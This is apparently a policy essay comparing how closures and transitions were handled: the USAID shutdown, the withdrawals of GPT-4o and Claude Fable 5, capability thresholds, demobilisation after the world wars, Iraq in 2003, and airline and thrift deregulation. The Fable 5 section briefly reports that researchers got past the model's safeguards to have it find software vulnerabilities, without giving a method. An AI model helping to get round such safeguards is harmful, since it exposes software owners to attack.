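The US Agency for International Development (USAID) closed in 2025 without that kind of preparation. On 20 January President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. Four days later the State Department issued a stop-work order that halted existing programmes as well as new spending. Devex, an aid-industry news organisation, reports that the order did not exempt even PEPFAR, the main US programme against HIV. One memo then limited the exceptions to emergency food aid, though an official could add others.

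Secretary of State Marco Rubio became acting head of USAID on 3 February. In March he announced the cancellation of 83% of its programmes, and on 1 July the State Department took over what remained. USAID still exists in law, but its few remaining staff mainly close out programmes, according to its Office of Inspector General (USAID OIG 2026).

The State Department began merging USAID into its own operations before it had finished a plan. Its inspector general found the plan still incomplete on 1 May and warned that officials might have to redo earlier work (Government Executive, 2025). Officials tracked the programmes to keep on a "Green List", which began as a spreadsheet. The list grew from 973 awards in late June to 1,709 in August, then fell to 1,504 at the end of September, according to the State Department OIG's *Evaluation of the Department of State’s Administration of Foreign Assistance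 Programs* (2026). Those 1,504 awards represented $51.5 billion in commitments, and the department had already paid out about $41 billion of that. Three months after the handover, 113 awards worth about $907 million still had no bureau or office in charge of them.

About a third of the offices that received awards had never managed foreign aid. The department created 838 posts to run the awards, far fewer than its bureaus had asked for, Simon Lewis of Reuters reported from the same evaluation. The department had still not fully carried out the inspector general's 2025 recommendations by July 2026. In March 2026 a GAO director told Congress that GAO had waited nearly eight months for answers about how the department planned to manage aid, according to Devex's *Watchdog*.

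Some supplies remained undelivered after the system meant to distribute them shut down. Devex also lists food that expired in Dubai and HIV medicine that sat on shelves in South Sudan.

The best-known projection of deaths is by Cavalcanti and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in mid-2025. They compared 133 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021 and estimated how death rates varied with USAID funding per person, after allowing for income, health care and other differences. They then simulated the years to 2030 with and without the cuts. The simulation with the cuts had about 14 million more deaths (range 8.5 to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among children under five.

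The range reflects statistical uncertainty within the model, and the model may itself be wrong. Countries that received more from USAID often received more from other donors too, and some were improving their health systems at the same time, so the model may overstate USAID's effect. The projection also assumes that the deep cuts last and that nobody else replaces the lost aid, although the State Department kept some programmes going. A tracker by Brooke Nichols, a health economist at Boston University, instead combined the funding lost by each type of programme with earlier estimates of the lives such funding saves. By November 2025, its estimate had reached about 600,000 deaths.

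Rubio denied in Congress in May 2025 that the cuts had killed anyone. In June 2026 the Democratic staff of the House Oversight Committee put the deaths so far in the hundreds of thousands (House Oversight Democrats, 2026). Their report is partisan, and none of these figures is a count of actual deaths, so the size of the toll is uncertain. But with HIV treatment interrupted and medicine undelivered, it is very hard to believe that the cuts killed no one.

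USAID's closure fails the tests of continuity and harm, and there is little to judge its dates and costs against because there was no finished plan. Officials stopped the work before deciding what to keep, whereas LIBOR's regulators had a replacement in place before they allowed the old rate to end.

### Three withdrawals of AI models

OpenAI gave users no notice when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. The software developer Simon Willison noted on his blog (2025) that old conversations opened in a newer model. Protests began within hours, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, VentureBeat reported.

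Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from nine days of the protest. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to argue in terms of users' rights (27.7% against 14.9%), but not measurably more likely to express grief or betrayal. Users seem to have objected both to losing the model and to how OpenAI removed it. But the posts came from only 381 accounts, and most ChatGPT users may have felt differently.

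OpenAI's next attempt to retire GPT-4o succeeded. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI 2026). It said that it had given newer models the warmth and creative help that people missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. Free users could not choose the model, so if OpenAI counted them, that lowered the percentage.

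Fifteen days was also on the short side for "plenty of notice". Anthropic had given two months' notice for its Claude 3 models in 2025, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. About 200 people held a mock funeral for Claude 3, but the models stayed retired.

Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid API, which lets other programs use its models, but they did not keep quite the model that ChatGPT users had known. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found that the later ChatGPT version left the API on 17 February and that OpenAI had offered no fixed copy of it.

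Wu collected 61,846 posts about GPT-4o from August 2025 to March 2026, and posting peaked around the model's retirement rather than its sudden removal. Among posts that made a demand, 46% were demands for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% were for access, and about 12% were for a fairer transition. Only 1% were for compensation or similar redress. These shares are approximate because Wu had a language model sort the posts and has not finished checking the accuracy of the sorting.

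Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, because of a government order. The order came in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which the company received at 5:21 p.m., according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. The letter barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

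The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 100 cybersecurity experts called for a reversal.

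Customers lost Fable 5 but kept Anthropic's older models. The workplace app Notion moved its custom AI agents to Claude Opus 4.8 within hours and classed the incident as minor, according to Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the company had also agreed to security commitments. The order had demanded that foreign nationals be kept from using the model, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear what had changed to prevent this.

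| | GPT-4o, August 2025 | GPT-4o, February 2026 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI | Commerce Department, though Anthropic cut off all users |
| Notice | None | 15 days | Hours at most |
| Replacement | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Older Claude models |
| Response | Protest within hours | More posts than in August | Appeal by more than 100 security experts |
| Result | Back within days for paying users | Stayed retired in ChatGPT | Back after 19 days |

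Advance notice alone probably does not explain why OpenAI did not reverse its 2026 retirement of GPT-4o. The company had also had six months to improve the replacement, and most users had moved to it. Protest was loudest when the fewest people were using the model, so the volume of complaints is a poor measure of how many people a withdrawal affects. Complaints can still reveal serious harm to a minority, which a usage figure of 0.1% would hide.

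### Calendar dates and capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a rule begins to apply. It suits AI in one important way, because nobody knows when a dangerous ability will appear. A rule tied to a date chosen today might take effect after the danger appears, or start years too early and hold back useful work.

Capability is hard to measure, so lawmakers have mostly used training compute as a substitute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP in an executive order by President Biden and 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act. It adds that a threshold draws a sharp line through risks that mostly rise gradually. Developers may also be able to stay below the line. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that an ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may need only 10²⁴ in one that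 reasons at length or tries many answers.

Testing for the ability itself avoids that problem, but the results can be unclear. Several developers said in 2025 that they could not rule out that further tests would show their models had crossed a threshold, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also points out that no set of thresholds for severe risk is generally accepted. Companies that write their own thresholds change them unilaterally, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). In the Fable 5 dispute, the government treated the bypass as grounds for cutting off access, Anthropic considered it minor, and neither could point to an agreed rule that settled the matter.

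A date is better for retiring a model already in use. The developer knows what the model does and roughly who depends on it, and customers can test a replacement beforehand. Congress gave airlines this kind of certainty in 1978, when it scheduled the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled their fares and routes, to close in 1985. AI models change too quickly for six years' notice, but two months is evidently possible. The date sets when the service ends but leaves open what happens to the weights.

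Slowing AI development needs both a fixed date and a capability test. A legislature could set the latest day on which limits begin for every frontier developer, and let a capability test bring that day forward but never push it back. Members of the Montreal Protocol tightened their schedules in much this way, though a review every four years would be far too slow for AI. A regulator could also start a waiting period on a fixed date and lengthen it if tests went badly. Congress could use the procedure it used for military base closures and have the limits take effect unless it rejected the whole package, which would make it harder for any one company to win an exemption. The weakness of setting a latest date is that the limits would bind developers even if the dangerous ability turned out to be years away.

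Emergencies will still require sudden withdrawals, but an order could at least state the reason, the condition for lifting it and a date for review. In the Fable 5 case, the White House adviser David Sacks publicly described a condition, that Anthropic fix the safety issue (InfoQ (2026)). But he offered it as a hope and gave no date, so Anthropic's customers could not tell whether to wait for Fable 5 or rebuild their products around another model.

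## Sending armies home

A closing date rarely applies to everyone at once. When a war ends, millions of soldiers want to leave immediately, but ships and trains can carry only some of them at a time, and governments still need troops to occupy the defeated country, so each government has to decide who goes first. Britain used one rule after the First World War and another after the Second, and the United States used a third in 1945.

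### Britain in 1919 and 1945

British officials began planning in 1916 and built the order of release around the needs of industry. Butler (2018), in *The British Soldier is no Bolshevik*, sets out the order, drawing on the historian Stephen Graubard's 1947 account:

1. "Demobilisers", whose civilian work would speed up the release of others
2. "Pivotal men", who could provide jobs for other people
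3. "Slip men", who had a slip of paper proving that a job was waiting for them
4. Everyone else

The slips caused most of the trouble. Men who could get one had often joined late in the war, so recent recruits went home before men who had served for years. Field Marshal Douglas Haig, who commanded the army in France, had warned in October 1917 that soldiers would "keenly watch the departures of others". The Army Council replied that the economy came first. It expected soldiers to behave because misconduct would delay their own return.

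On 3 January 1919, as many as 10,000 soldiers at Folkestone refused to board ships back to France. The army released those with job contracts, gave a week's leave to those whose papers were incomplete and sent the rest back to duty. Strikes spread within a day. By Butler's conservative estimate, more than 52,000 soldiers, about 1.5% of the men under arms, joined them in the following week. The leniency at Folkestone probably encouraged the strikes by showing soldiers that striking could get them released sooner.

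The strikers were angry partly because releases seemed slow. The army had already released over 330,000 men in the seven weeks after the armistice, but during the December election politicians had promised fast releases, and newspapers had printed long lists of delays. Many strikers were also angry about which men were leaving first. Men of the Army Service Corps, many with more than two years in France, drove to Whitehall because they had heard that their branch would go last.

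Winston Churchill became Secretary of State for War on 10 January and had a new rule within a week. Men who had enlisted in 1914 or 1915, about 2.2 million, would go home as soon as there was transport. Those who had joined since the start of 1916 would stay on as occupation troops, with higher pay and extra leave. Churchill briefed the newspapers privately before the announcement on 30 January.

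On the same day, troops with machine guns surrounded a camp at Calais and ended a strike there without firing. Haig wanted the leaders shot, but Churchill opposed this and they went to prison. Smaller protests continued for months despite the new rule, but Butler finds none on the scale of Calais. The Long, Long Trail's *Demobilisation and discharge* reports that most of the wartime soldiers were civilians again by the end of 1919.

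For the next war the government chose a rule based on age and length of service. Two months of service counted as much as one year of age, as a wartime briefing in the IBCC Digital Archive's *Officers advanced school* explains. A soldier could work out his place by converting his service into years of age:

equivalent age = age in years + months of service ÷ 2

A man of 22 with 48 months' service scored 22 + 24 = 46, the same as a man of 46 who had just joined. A man of 30 with two years' service scored 42 and left the army later than either of them. Age served as a proxy for family responsibilities, so most men did not have to prove that they had any.

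Overseas service did not count towards a man's place in the queue for release. A minister told Parliament in October 1944 that the difficulties of including it fairly were "insuperable" (Hansard, 1944). The government gave extra leave instead. Industry could get some men early through a separate group called Class B. These men received three weeks' paid leave instead of eight, and the army could recall them if they left the work for which it had released them.

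John Profumo, a member of Parliament who flew back from the Italian front for a debate in November 1944, said most people accepted the plan as "basically sound and equitable" (Hansard, 1944). In the same speech, he worried that commanders might keep their most useful men by calling them militarily necessary, and that Class B men might take the jobs of soldiers who came home later. The government kept to the rule after the war. In October 1945 the Minister of Labour refused to consider immediately releasing everyone with five years' service (Hansard, 1945).

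People generally accepted the order of release but were still impatient with its pace. In January 1946 tens of thousands of men went on strike at Royal Air Force bases across Asia and the Middle East. One of their main complaints was that the air force was working through the same release groups more slowly than the army.

### The American points system

After the First World War, the US Army sent whole divisions home together. By 1945 many divisions contained both veterans and replacements who had arrived a few months earlier, so releasing them as units would have been unfair. The War Department polled soldiers and found that they agreed, as History News Network's *Today's the Anniversary of R-Day!* (2017) recounts. It therefore gave each soldier a personal score, using the values listed in the National WWII Museum's *The Points Were All That Mattered*:

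| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Each month in the Army | 1 |
| Each month overseas | 1 more |
| Each campaign | 5 |
| Each medal for merit or valour, or Purple Heart for a wound | 5 |
| Each dependent child, up to three | 12 |

The Army magazine Yank (1944) warned its readers that they would get no points toward release for their age or for having a wife. The first threshold for release, in May 1945, was 85 points.

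Take a childless soldier who joined in January 1942, spent 20 months overseas, fought in two campaigns and was wounded once. In May 1945 he had:

40 + 20 + (2 × 5) + 5 = 75 points

That left him ten points short of 85. One child would have raised his score to 87, and two more campaign credits would have raised it to exactly 85. Some men did gain credits late, because the Army was still awarding them after it had begun to sort men by score. The 2nd Division learned that it had earned two more days before it was due to sail from Europe, which immediately qualified another 2,700 of its men for discharge.

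Soldiers had several complaints about the formula. Childless men pointed out that they might have become fathers if the Army had not sent them abroad. Combat troops resented that clerks behind the lines earned the same credit for each month overseas. The system also released the most experienced people first, so units preparing to invade Japan stood to lose up to 23,000 veterans. Even so, Robert Patterson, then Under Secretary of War, refused to release railway workers and miners out of turn. He thought changing the rules would break faith with the soldiers.

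### Why the protests came anyway

Japan surrendered in August 1945, and by the end of the year the Army had brought more than four million soldiers home and lowered the discharge threshold to 50 points. Early in January 1946 the War Department announced that monthly releases would fall from 800,000 to 300,000. In Manila, 2,500 men marched on their headquarters, and thousands more filled the main plaza that night. About 3,500 went on hunger strike on Guam. In Frankfurt, armed paratroopers broke up a crowd of 5,000. The historian R. Alton Lee later judged that many of these actions met the definition of mutiny.

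Sharp (1976), in *Bring the Boys Home*, puts much of the blame on promises that the Army could not all keep at once. It had promised to release men by points, but also to release older men, bring back divisions that had seen heavy combat and discharge anyone it did not need. General George Marshall had also raised the possibility that everyone with two years' service could leave by late winter. Each promise answered some public demand and put more people into the same queue for ships. At one stage the Army was due to send 77,000 men home from the Philippines, but only 37,000 sailed, many of whom had qualified by age rather than points.

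The Army had also released men faster than it could replace them. By the end of 1945 it had discharged over 1.5 million more men than it had originally estimated. It had asked the draft for 50,000 recruits a month but received 41,000 in September and 21,000 in December. General Dwight Eisenhower, by then Chief of Staff, told Congress that at this rate the country would "run out of Army".

As men with high scores went home, the points system also left behind mostly men with low scores, which its designers seem not to have prepared for. Many of those who remained did supply or office work in places such as Manila, and they could see ships leaving partly empty. Patterson, now Secretary of War, made matters worse by telling reporters that soldiers were still earning points, although the Army had frozen all scores in September.

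Eisenhower issued a new schedule on 15 January. Enlisted men with 45 points or 30 months' service would be home or on a ship by 30 April, and those with 40 points or two years' service by 30 June. These dates were later than Marshall had led soldiers to hope, but they were definite. The protests died down within about two and a half weeks of starting. The schedule may not be the only reason, since commanders had also banned further meetings in some places and met the protesters in others. Sharp thinks it helped that men finally knew when they could leave.

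By July 1947 the US Army had shrunk from eight million to 684,000. Buchanan and Lawlor (2026) argue in *Demobilization, Disintegration, and Mutiny* that shrinking so fast left the government with very few military options as civil war broke out in China. Sharp thinks the danger to the United States itself was smaller than people feared, because the Soviet Union was also demobilising quickly. Both may be right, since a country can be safe at home and still lose influence abroad.

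### How the US economy took the soldiers back

The men coming home needed work just as the government was cancelling its war orders, and many economists expected mass unemployment. Everett Hagen, an official in the agency that planned the return to a peacetime economy, collected their estimates in 1945 and made two projections, one more favourable than the other. Few of the estimates lay outside the range between them. Hagen and Kirkpatrick (1947), in *Forecasting Gross National Product and Employment during the Transition Period*, compare the results with what happened. Even the favourable projection, which they had thought the most likely, had unemployment three times too high:

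| First quarter of 1946, in millions | Favourable forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian employment | 46.5 | 51.2 |
| Armed forces | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Unemployed | 8.1 | 2.7 |
| Total labour force | 62.8 | 58.9 |

The forecast overstated unemployment by 5.4 million. Of that, 3.9 million arose because fewer people were working or looking for work than expected. The other 1.5 million is the difference between two further errors, since civilian employers had 4.7 million more workers than forecast and the armed forces had 3.2 million fewer.

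Hagen and Kirkpatrick admit they had overlooked the simple fact that many veterans would rest before looking for a job. This alone kept 1.5 to 2 million people out of the civilian workforce for a time. The tax system also helped. Until the end of 1945, companies that paid the wartime excess-profits tax could keep extra workers at a net cost of 14.5 cents per dollar of wages, so some held on to staff while they converted their factories. Households also spent more than expected, especially on food.

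Fujita, Ramey and Roded (2024) revisit the puzzle with better data in *Why Didn't the U.S. Unemployment Rate Rise at the End of WWII?* Government purchases fell by 70% within a year and total output fell by 24%. Based on the usual relation between output and jobs, unemployment should have risen by about 12 percentage points, but it rose by about three, to a peak of 4.2% in spring 1946.

Long holidays and a return to education explain the whole fall in men's participation in the workforce. Many women aged 20 to 44 also left. In surveys from the time, they cited home and family more often than being pushed out by returning men. Those answers may understate the pressure on them, since many people expected women to give up wartime jobs.

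Most people who lost or left a civilian job and stayed in the workforce moved straight into another one. Soldiers soon regained the kind of position they had held before the war, though usually with a different employer. Workers who lost their war jobs tended to end up in lower-ranking occupations. These findings come from work histories collected in a 1951 survey, mostly in three cities. The survey covered only people who had worked in 1950, so it misses anyone who had left the workforce for good by then and probably makes the transition look smoother than it was.

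Congress had prepared for part of this before the fighting stopped. The Contract Settlement Act of July 1944 let the government cancel war contracts and pay firms quickly for unfinished work, including advances while officials settled the full claim. Manufacturers could then clear their factories and start making civilian goods. The GI Bill, passed that June, gave veterans tuition and living allowances, guaranteed loans for homes and businesses, and paid up to a year of unemployment benefit. About 7.8 million veterans used it for education or training, although local officials and banks often kept Black veterans from its benefits.

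These laws gave people time and income but could not create enough jobs by themselves. Fujita and colleagues attribute the new jobs to the war, which had crowded out private investment for years. Families lacked houses and cars, and firms lacked machinery. When the government stopped buying nearly half of the country's output, private buyers took its place. Without that pent-up demand, time off or college might only have delayed unemployment.

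### Iraq in 2003

Paul Bremer arrived in Baghdad in May 2003 to lead the Coalition Provisional Authority, the US-run occupation government. On 16 May he banned the four highest ranks of Saddam Hussein's Baath party from public jobs. A week later he dissolved the army, the defence ministry and the intelligence services. In *US Blunders in Iraq* (2010), the political scientist James Pfiffner estimates that the first order removed between 85,000 and 100,000 people from their jobs. The second order covered about 385,000 members of the armed forces.

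In March, President George W. Bush had approved a plan to keep the regular army and have it help with reconstruction. Bremer and his defence adviser, Walter Slocombe, prepared the order to dissolve the army and cleared it with senior civilians at the Pentagon. Pfiffner finds that they did not consult Secretary of State Colin Powell or the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice. Bremer mentioned the plan to Bush in a letter the day before he signed the order, and Bush did not stop him.

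The order promised most soldiers a final payment but did not specify the amount or date. It presumed that anyone ranked colonel or above was a senior Baathist and excluded them unless they could show otherwise. For weeks, hundreds of thousands of men with military training had no pay and did not know whether they would ever get any. Former soldiers protested in Baghdad, and on 18 June American troops killed two of them. Five days later the authority announced a single payment for conscripts and monthly stipends of $50 to $150 for career soldiers, which it began to pay in July.

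Bremer and Slocombe replied to critics of the order dissolving the Iraqi army that there was no army left to dissolve. The conscripts had deserted, looters had stripped the barracks, and recalling the mostly Sunni officers might have turned Shia and Kurdish Iraqis against the occupation. They were right that the soldiers had already gone home. But American officers had been discussing a recall with Iraqi commanders and had started to register men for emergency pay, and the order took away the soldiers' prospect of returning.

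Pfiffner concludes that the two orders fuelled the insurgency by leaving so many armed men humiliated and without income. Former officers joined and led insurgent groups, and some later held senior posts in Islamic State. But attacks on American troops had begun before the orders. The occupiers had too few soldiers to stop looting or guard ammunition stores, and many Sunnis would have resented losing power whatever happened to the army. Because the orders came only a week apart, nobody can separate their effects. The orders very probably made the insurgency larger and more skilful, but it is much harder to argue that there would have been no insurgency without them.

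### What programmes for former fighters achieve

Researchers have tested in several countries whether paying and retraining soldiers keeps them peaceful. The effects were more modest than the Iraq case might suggest.

Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein surveyed 1,043 former fighters in Sierra Leone for *Demobilization and Reintegration* (2007). They found little evidence that those who had gone through the internationally funded programme did better at returning to civilian life than those who had not. Fighters from the units that were most abusive towards civilians had the greatest trouble gaining acceptance from their neighbours. The comparison is imperfect because fighters chose whether to join the programme, and those who stayed out may have needed less help. They may also have benefited from a peace that the programme supported.

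In Burundi, an administrative failure made a fairer comparison possible. Three organisations were giving former fighters training and goods for starting a small business, and one of them was about a year late. In *Reintegrating Rebels into Civilian Life* (2013), Michael Gilligan, Eric Mvukiyehe and Cyrus Samii compared fighters in its area with similar ones elsewhere. The programme reduced the share living in poverty by 20 to 35 percentage points, but the fighters it helped were no more satisfied with the peace process or favourable to the government than those in the delayed area.

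Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan's *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?* (2016) reports a randomised trial in Liberia with more than 1,000 men, many of them former fighters, who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. A lottery decided who would be offered several months of farm training and counselling, followed by tools and supplies. Fourteen months after the programme ended, the men who had accepted were earning more from farming and spending about a fifth less time on illegal work. They also showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in the war that had broken out in neighbouring Ivory Coast.

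The most useful result came from men who, because of a supply problem, had not yet received all their supplies and were expecting cash instead. They cut back on illegal and mercenary activity more than anyone else. Expecting future payments seems to have given them a reason to stay out of trouble, whereas training without capital appeared to do little. This finding is less secure than the main one because the men were not assigned to this group by lottery.

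A later trial in Liberia suggests that the effects can last. Blattman and colleagues offered 999 men at high risk of crime or violence, some of them former fighters, eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years* (2023) reports that crimes such as theft were still down by roughly half among men who had received both.

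*Explaining Recidivism of Ex-combatants in Colombia* (2018), by Oliver Kaplan and Enzo Nussio, matched a survey of former fighters with police records. Men were more likely to return to crime if they lived near criminal groups, had weak family ties or had little schooling. The link with nearby criminal groups is a correlation, but it fits the Liberian evidence that people weigh peaceful work against their other options.

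### Fair queues and new work in AI

A slowdown in AI would create queues too. Developers would wait to use their new models in research, and some would ask for exemptions. These could cause suspicion, as the British slips did in 1918, when a man's place in the queue depended on an employer's document that his comrades could not check. The same could happen under a research compute cap that exempts safety work if each company labels its own jobs. A waiting period that starts when an auditor receives a model's fingerprint is closer to the rule of 1944, since a regulator could publish the start dates and let everyone work out who is next. Exemptions could also carry a disadvantage, as early release did for Class B men. An exempt company might have to accept closer monitoring, for instance.

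AI developers can manipulate a formula more easily than soldiers could. A soldier could not add months to his service after the Army had set the cutoff date, but a developer that knows the rule in advance can change when it saves a model or how it divides its training. There are also only a few frontier developers, and each has lobbyists and a strong interest in the details of the rule. A regulator would need some discretion to deal with evasion, which makes it more important to publish the reasons for each exception.

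The American protests are a reason to check capacity before promising a date. If a government tells developers they can resume once auditors have reviewed their safety work, it needs enough auditors to finish on time. Otherwise it will have to choose, as the Army did, between breaking its promise and releasing too much too soon.

Researchers would also need somewhere to go. Under a research compute cap, a company's staff could move with its compute, from capability research to customer services and safety work, without changing employer. If the company dismissed them instead, they might join a developer outside the limits, which is also what governments feared that weapons scientists would do after the Cold War. The Liberian trial suggests spreading payments over time and making them depend on staying out of forbidden work. How far that carries over is uncertain, because leading AI researchers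 are rich and sought after, and a small stipend will not hold them. Access to compute and interesting problems in safety research might do more. (Workers whose jobs AI takes over are a much larger group, and their prospects depend on demand for other labour, as they did in 1946.)

The order in which staff leave a closing AI company also affects safety. If the longest-serving staff could leave first, the company might lose the engineers who best understand its models and security while the weights still needed protection. It could avoid this by identifying essential posts before the closure and paying the people in them extra to stay until a set date, much as Churchill did for the soldiers he kept in 1919.

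## Removing controls in the right order

Governments that deregulate an industry also have to choose the order in which to remove legal controls on what firms may do or charge. Controls often work in pairs. A government that insures bank deposits, for example, also inspects the banks, because bankers could otherwise take risks at its expense. If it drops the inspections and keeps the insurance, it may end up worse off than if it had dropped both. A control can go early if something else, such as competition or another agency, already serves the same purpose, but it has to stay while it limits the danger from another rule still in force.

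Between 1978 and 2001, American governments deregulated airlines in a workable order, and savings institutions and Californian electricity in a disastrous one.

### The end of the Civil Aeronautics Board

From 1938 the federal government decided which airlines could fly each route and what they could charge. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) held these powers from 1940. It based fares on costs plus a fixed return, so airlines had little reason to cut costs and competed mainly on service. GAO's *Airline Deregulation* (2006) notes that the number of large interstate airlines fell from 16 to 10 by 1974, although 79 new airlines had applied to enter the market.

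The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 removed the controls in stages, with dates that GAO's *The Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (1980) lists:

- On 31 December 1981, most control over domestic routes ended.
- On 1 January 1983, control over domestic fares ended.
- On 1 January 1985, the board closed unless Congress decided otherwise.

Airlines could therefore enter each other's routes before they were fully free to set fares, which gave competition time to develop. In practice the board relaxed both controls well before the deadlines, so the exact dates are less instructive than what stayed in place. Safety rules stayed because a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), was responsible for them. In the week the board closed, the FAA's *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 38 Certification and Operating Requirements* (1985) extended an interim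 rule that the agency had written in 1978 to address questions raised by deregulation.

Congress also replaced a hidden subsidy with an open one. Under the old fares, passengers on long flights had subsidised those on short ones, and competition would end that. So the act created the Essential Air Service programme, which pays airlines to keep a minimum service to small communities that would otherwise lose it. In 2006 it supported about 150 communities for $109 million.

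The board's smaller duties almost ended up with no agency to carry them out. In 1980 GAO warned that the act did not address many of them, including most consumer protection. The obvious successor, the Federal Trade Commission, could not by law regulate airlines. The board had set up six task forces to plan its closure, but they worked mostly on where to transfer staff. Bills to settle the matter failed in 1981. Six months before the closure, GAO's *Legislation Needed To Clarify Future Of Consumer Protection And Federal Preemption* (1984) found that some protections would lapse and others would survive with no agency able to enforce them. The board had received more than 8,000 consumer complaints the year before.

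The *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* became law on 4 October, less than three months before the board closed. Its catch-all clause, which Congress could have written just as easily in 1978, gave the Department of Transportation the board's staff, records and all powers not already ended or assigned.

Fares fell a long way after deregulation, though the benefit depended on the route. GAO's figures are in 2005 dollars:

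| Round trip | 1980 | 2005 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trips, median fare | $414 | $256 | −38% |
| Over 1,500 miles, median fare | $680 | $326 | −52% |
| 250 miles or less, median fare | $230 | $201 | −13% |
| Least-travelled routes, average fare | $412 | $348 | −16% |

The average number of airlines competing on a route rose from 2.2 to 3.5, although passengers had to change planes more often. How much of this was due to deregulation is disputed. Fares per mile had been falling since the early 1960s, partly because of jets, and did not fall noticeably faster after 1978. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated that fares up to 1993 averaged 22% less than they would have under regulation. Their estimate depends on a formula for the fares the board would have set, and a former official who calculated that formula told GAO that the board's real method was more complicated.

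The losses fell on workers and the older airlines. Congress had promised compensation and first claim on new airline jobs to people who lost theirs because of deregulation. But the Department of Labor delayed the rules, Congress never provided the money, and airlines fought the hiring right in court. No one had received a payment when Congress repealed the scheme in 1998. By 2005, airlines had filed for bankruptcy 162 times. United and US Airways used bankruptcy to end their pension plans, which cost the federal pension insurer nearly $10 billion and the airlines' employees and retirees more than $5 billion in promised benefits. GAO attributes these losses partly to cheaper competitors and partly to bad management and weak pension rules.

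Competition also needed more protection than the reformers had expected. The American Prospect (1992) argued that they had wrongly assumed new airlines could enter the market easily, and that later governments had let competition weaken by leaving the industry alone. The 1984 act had kept federal review of airline mergers until 1989, but the Department of Transportation approved two large mergers in 1986 over the objections of the Department of Justice. Once fare control had ended, merger control was needed to help restrain fares, but officials hardly used it.

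### Savings and loans

Savings and loan institutions, or thrifts, took deposits and lent most of the money as long-term, fixed-rate mortgages. Federal limits on deposit interest rates kept their costs down. Market rates rose sharply in the late 1970s, and the government phased out the limits in the early 1980s. Thrifts then had to pay more for deposits while their old mortgages earned no more than before.

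Federal and state governments tried to help troubled thrifts recover by earning more. They allowed riskier lending, lowered the capital that owners had to put at risk and accepted accounting methods that made this capital look larger. They did not increase the number of examiners to match, and in some years it fell. Congress had raised the limit on insured deposits from $40,000 to $100,000 in 1980, and a federal insurer continued to guarantee them.

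This gave failing thrifts a reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift owes insured depositors $100 million but has only $98 million in assets. It can make safe loans that keep their value, or a risky investment that is equally likely to gain $12 million or lose $20 million:

| Choice | Assets afterwards | Left for the owners | Paid by the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe loans | $98 million | $0 | $2 million |
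| Gamble that succeeds | $110 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Gamble that fails | $78 million | $0 | $22 million |

The gamble loses $4 million on average, but it is worth $5 million to the owners, who would get nothing from safe loans. It raises the insurer's expected bill from $2 million to $11 million. Depositors have no reason to object, because they get their money back either way. If the thrift had $115 million in assets, the owners would keep $15 million by making safe loans and an average of $13.5 million by gambling, so they would choose the safe loans. Capital requirements are meant to ensure that owners have enough of their own money at stake to make that choice, and the government had relaxed those requirements.

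By the end of 1986, 441 thrifts were insolvent on their own books and another 533 had almost no capital. Together they held 47% of the industry's assets. These figures come from Curry and Shibut's *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (2000), published in a journal of the FDIC, the federal bank deposit insurer. Closing a thrift meant paying its depositors at once. The thrifts' own insurer was also insolvent by then and lacked the money to do this, so many insolvent thrifts stayed open and could keep making risky bets.

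Between 1986 and 1995 the authorities closed or sold 1,043 thrifts with $519 billion in assets. Curry and Shibut put the cost at $152.9 billion, of which taxpayers paid $123.8 billion and the industry $29.1 billion. Nobody can say exactly how much of that cost came from deregulation, because high interest rates, regional recessions and a change in property taxation also contributed. The old limits on deposit interest could not have lasted once savers found better rates elsewhere. But the government could have strengthened inspection and closed insolvent thrifts before it allowed riskier lending.

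Congress finally abolished the insurer in August 1989 and created the Resolution Trust Corporation to deal with the failed thrifts. It gave the corporation $50 billion and a closing date of the end of 1996. The money was not enough, and Congress had to approve more three times. In 1991, official forecasts of the corporation's costs rose to between $100 billion and $160 billion. Property prices then recovered, which helped reduce the cost, and the corporation's work ended up costing $82.7 billion directly.

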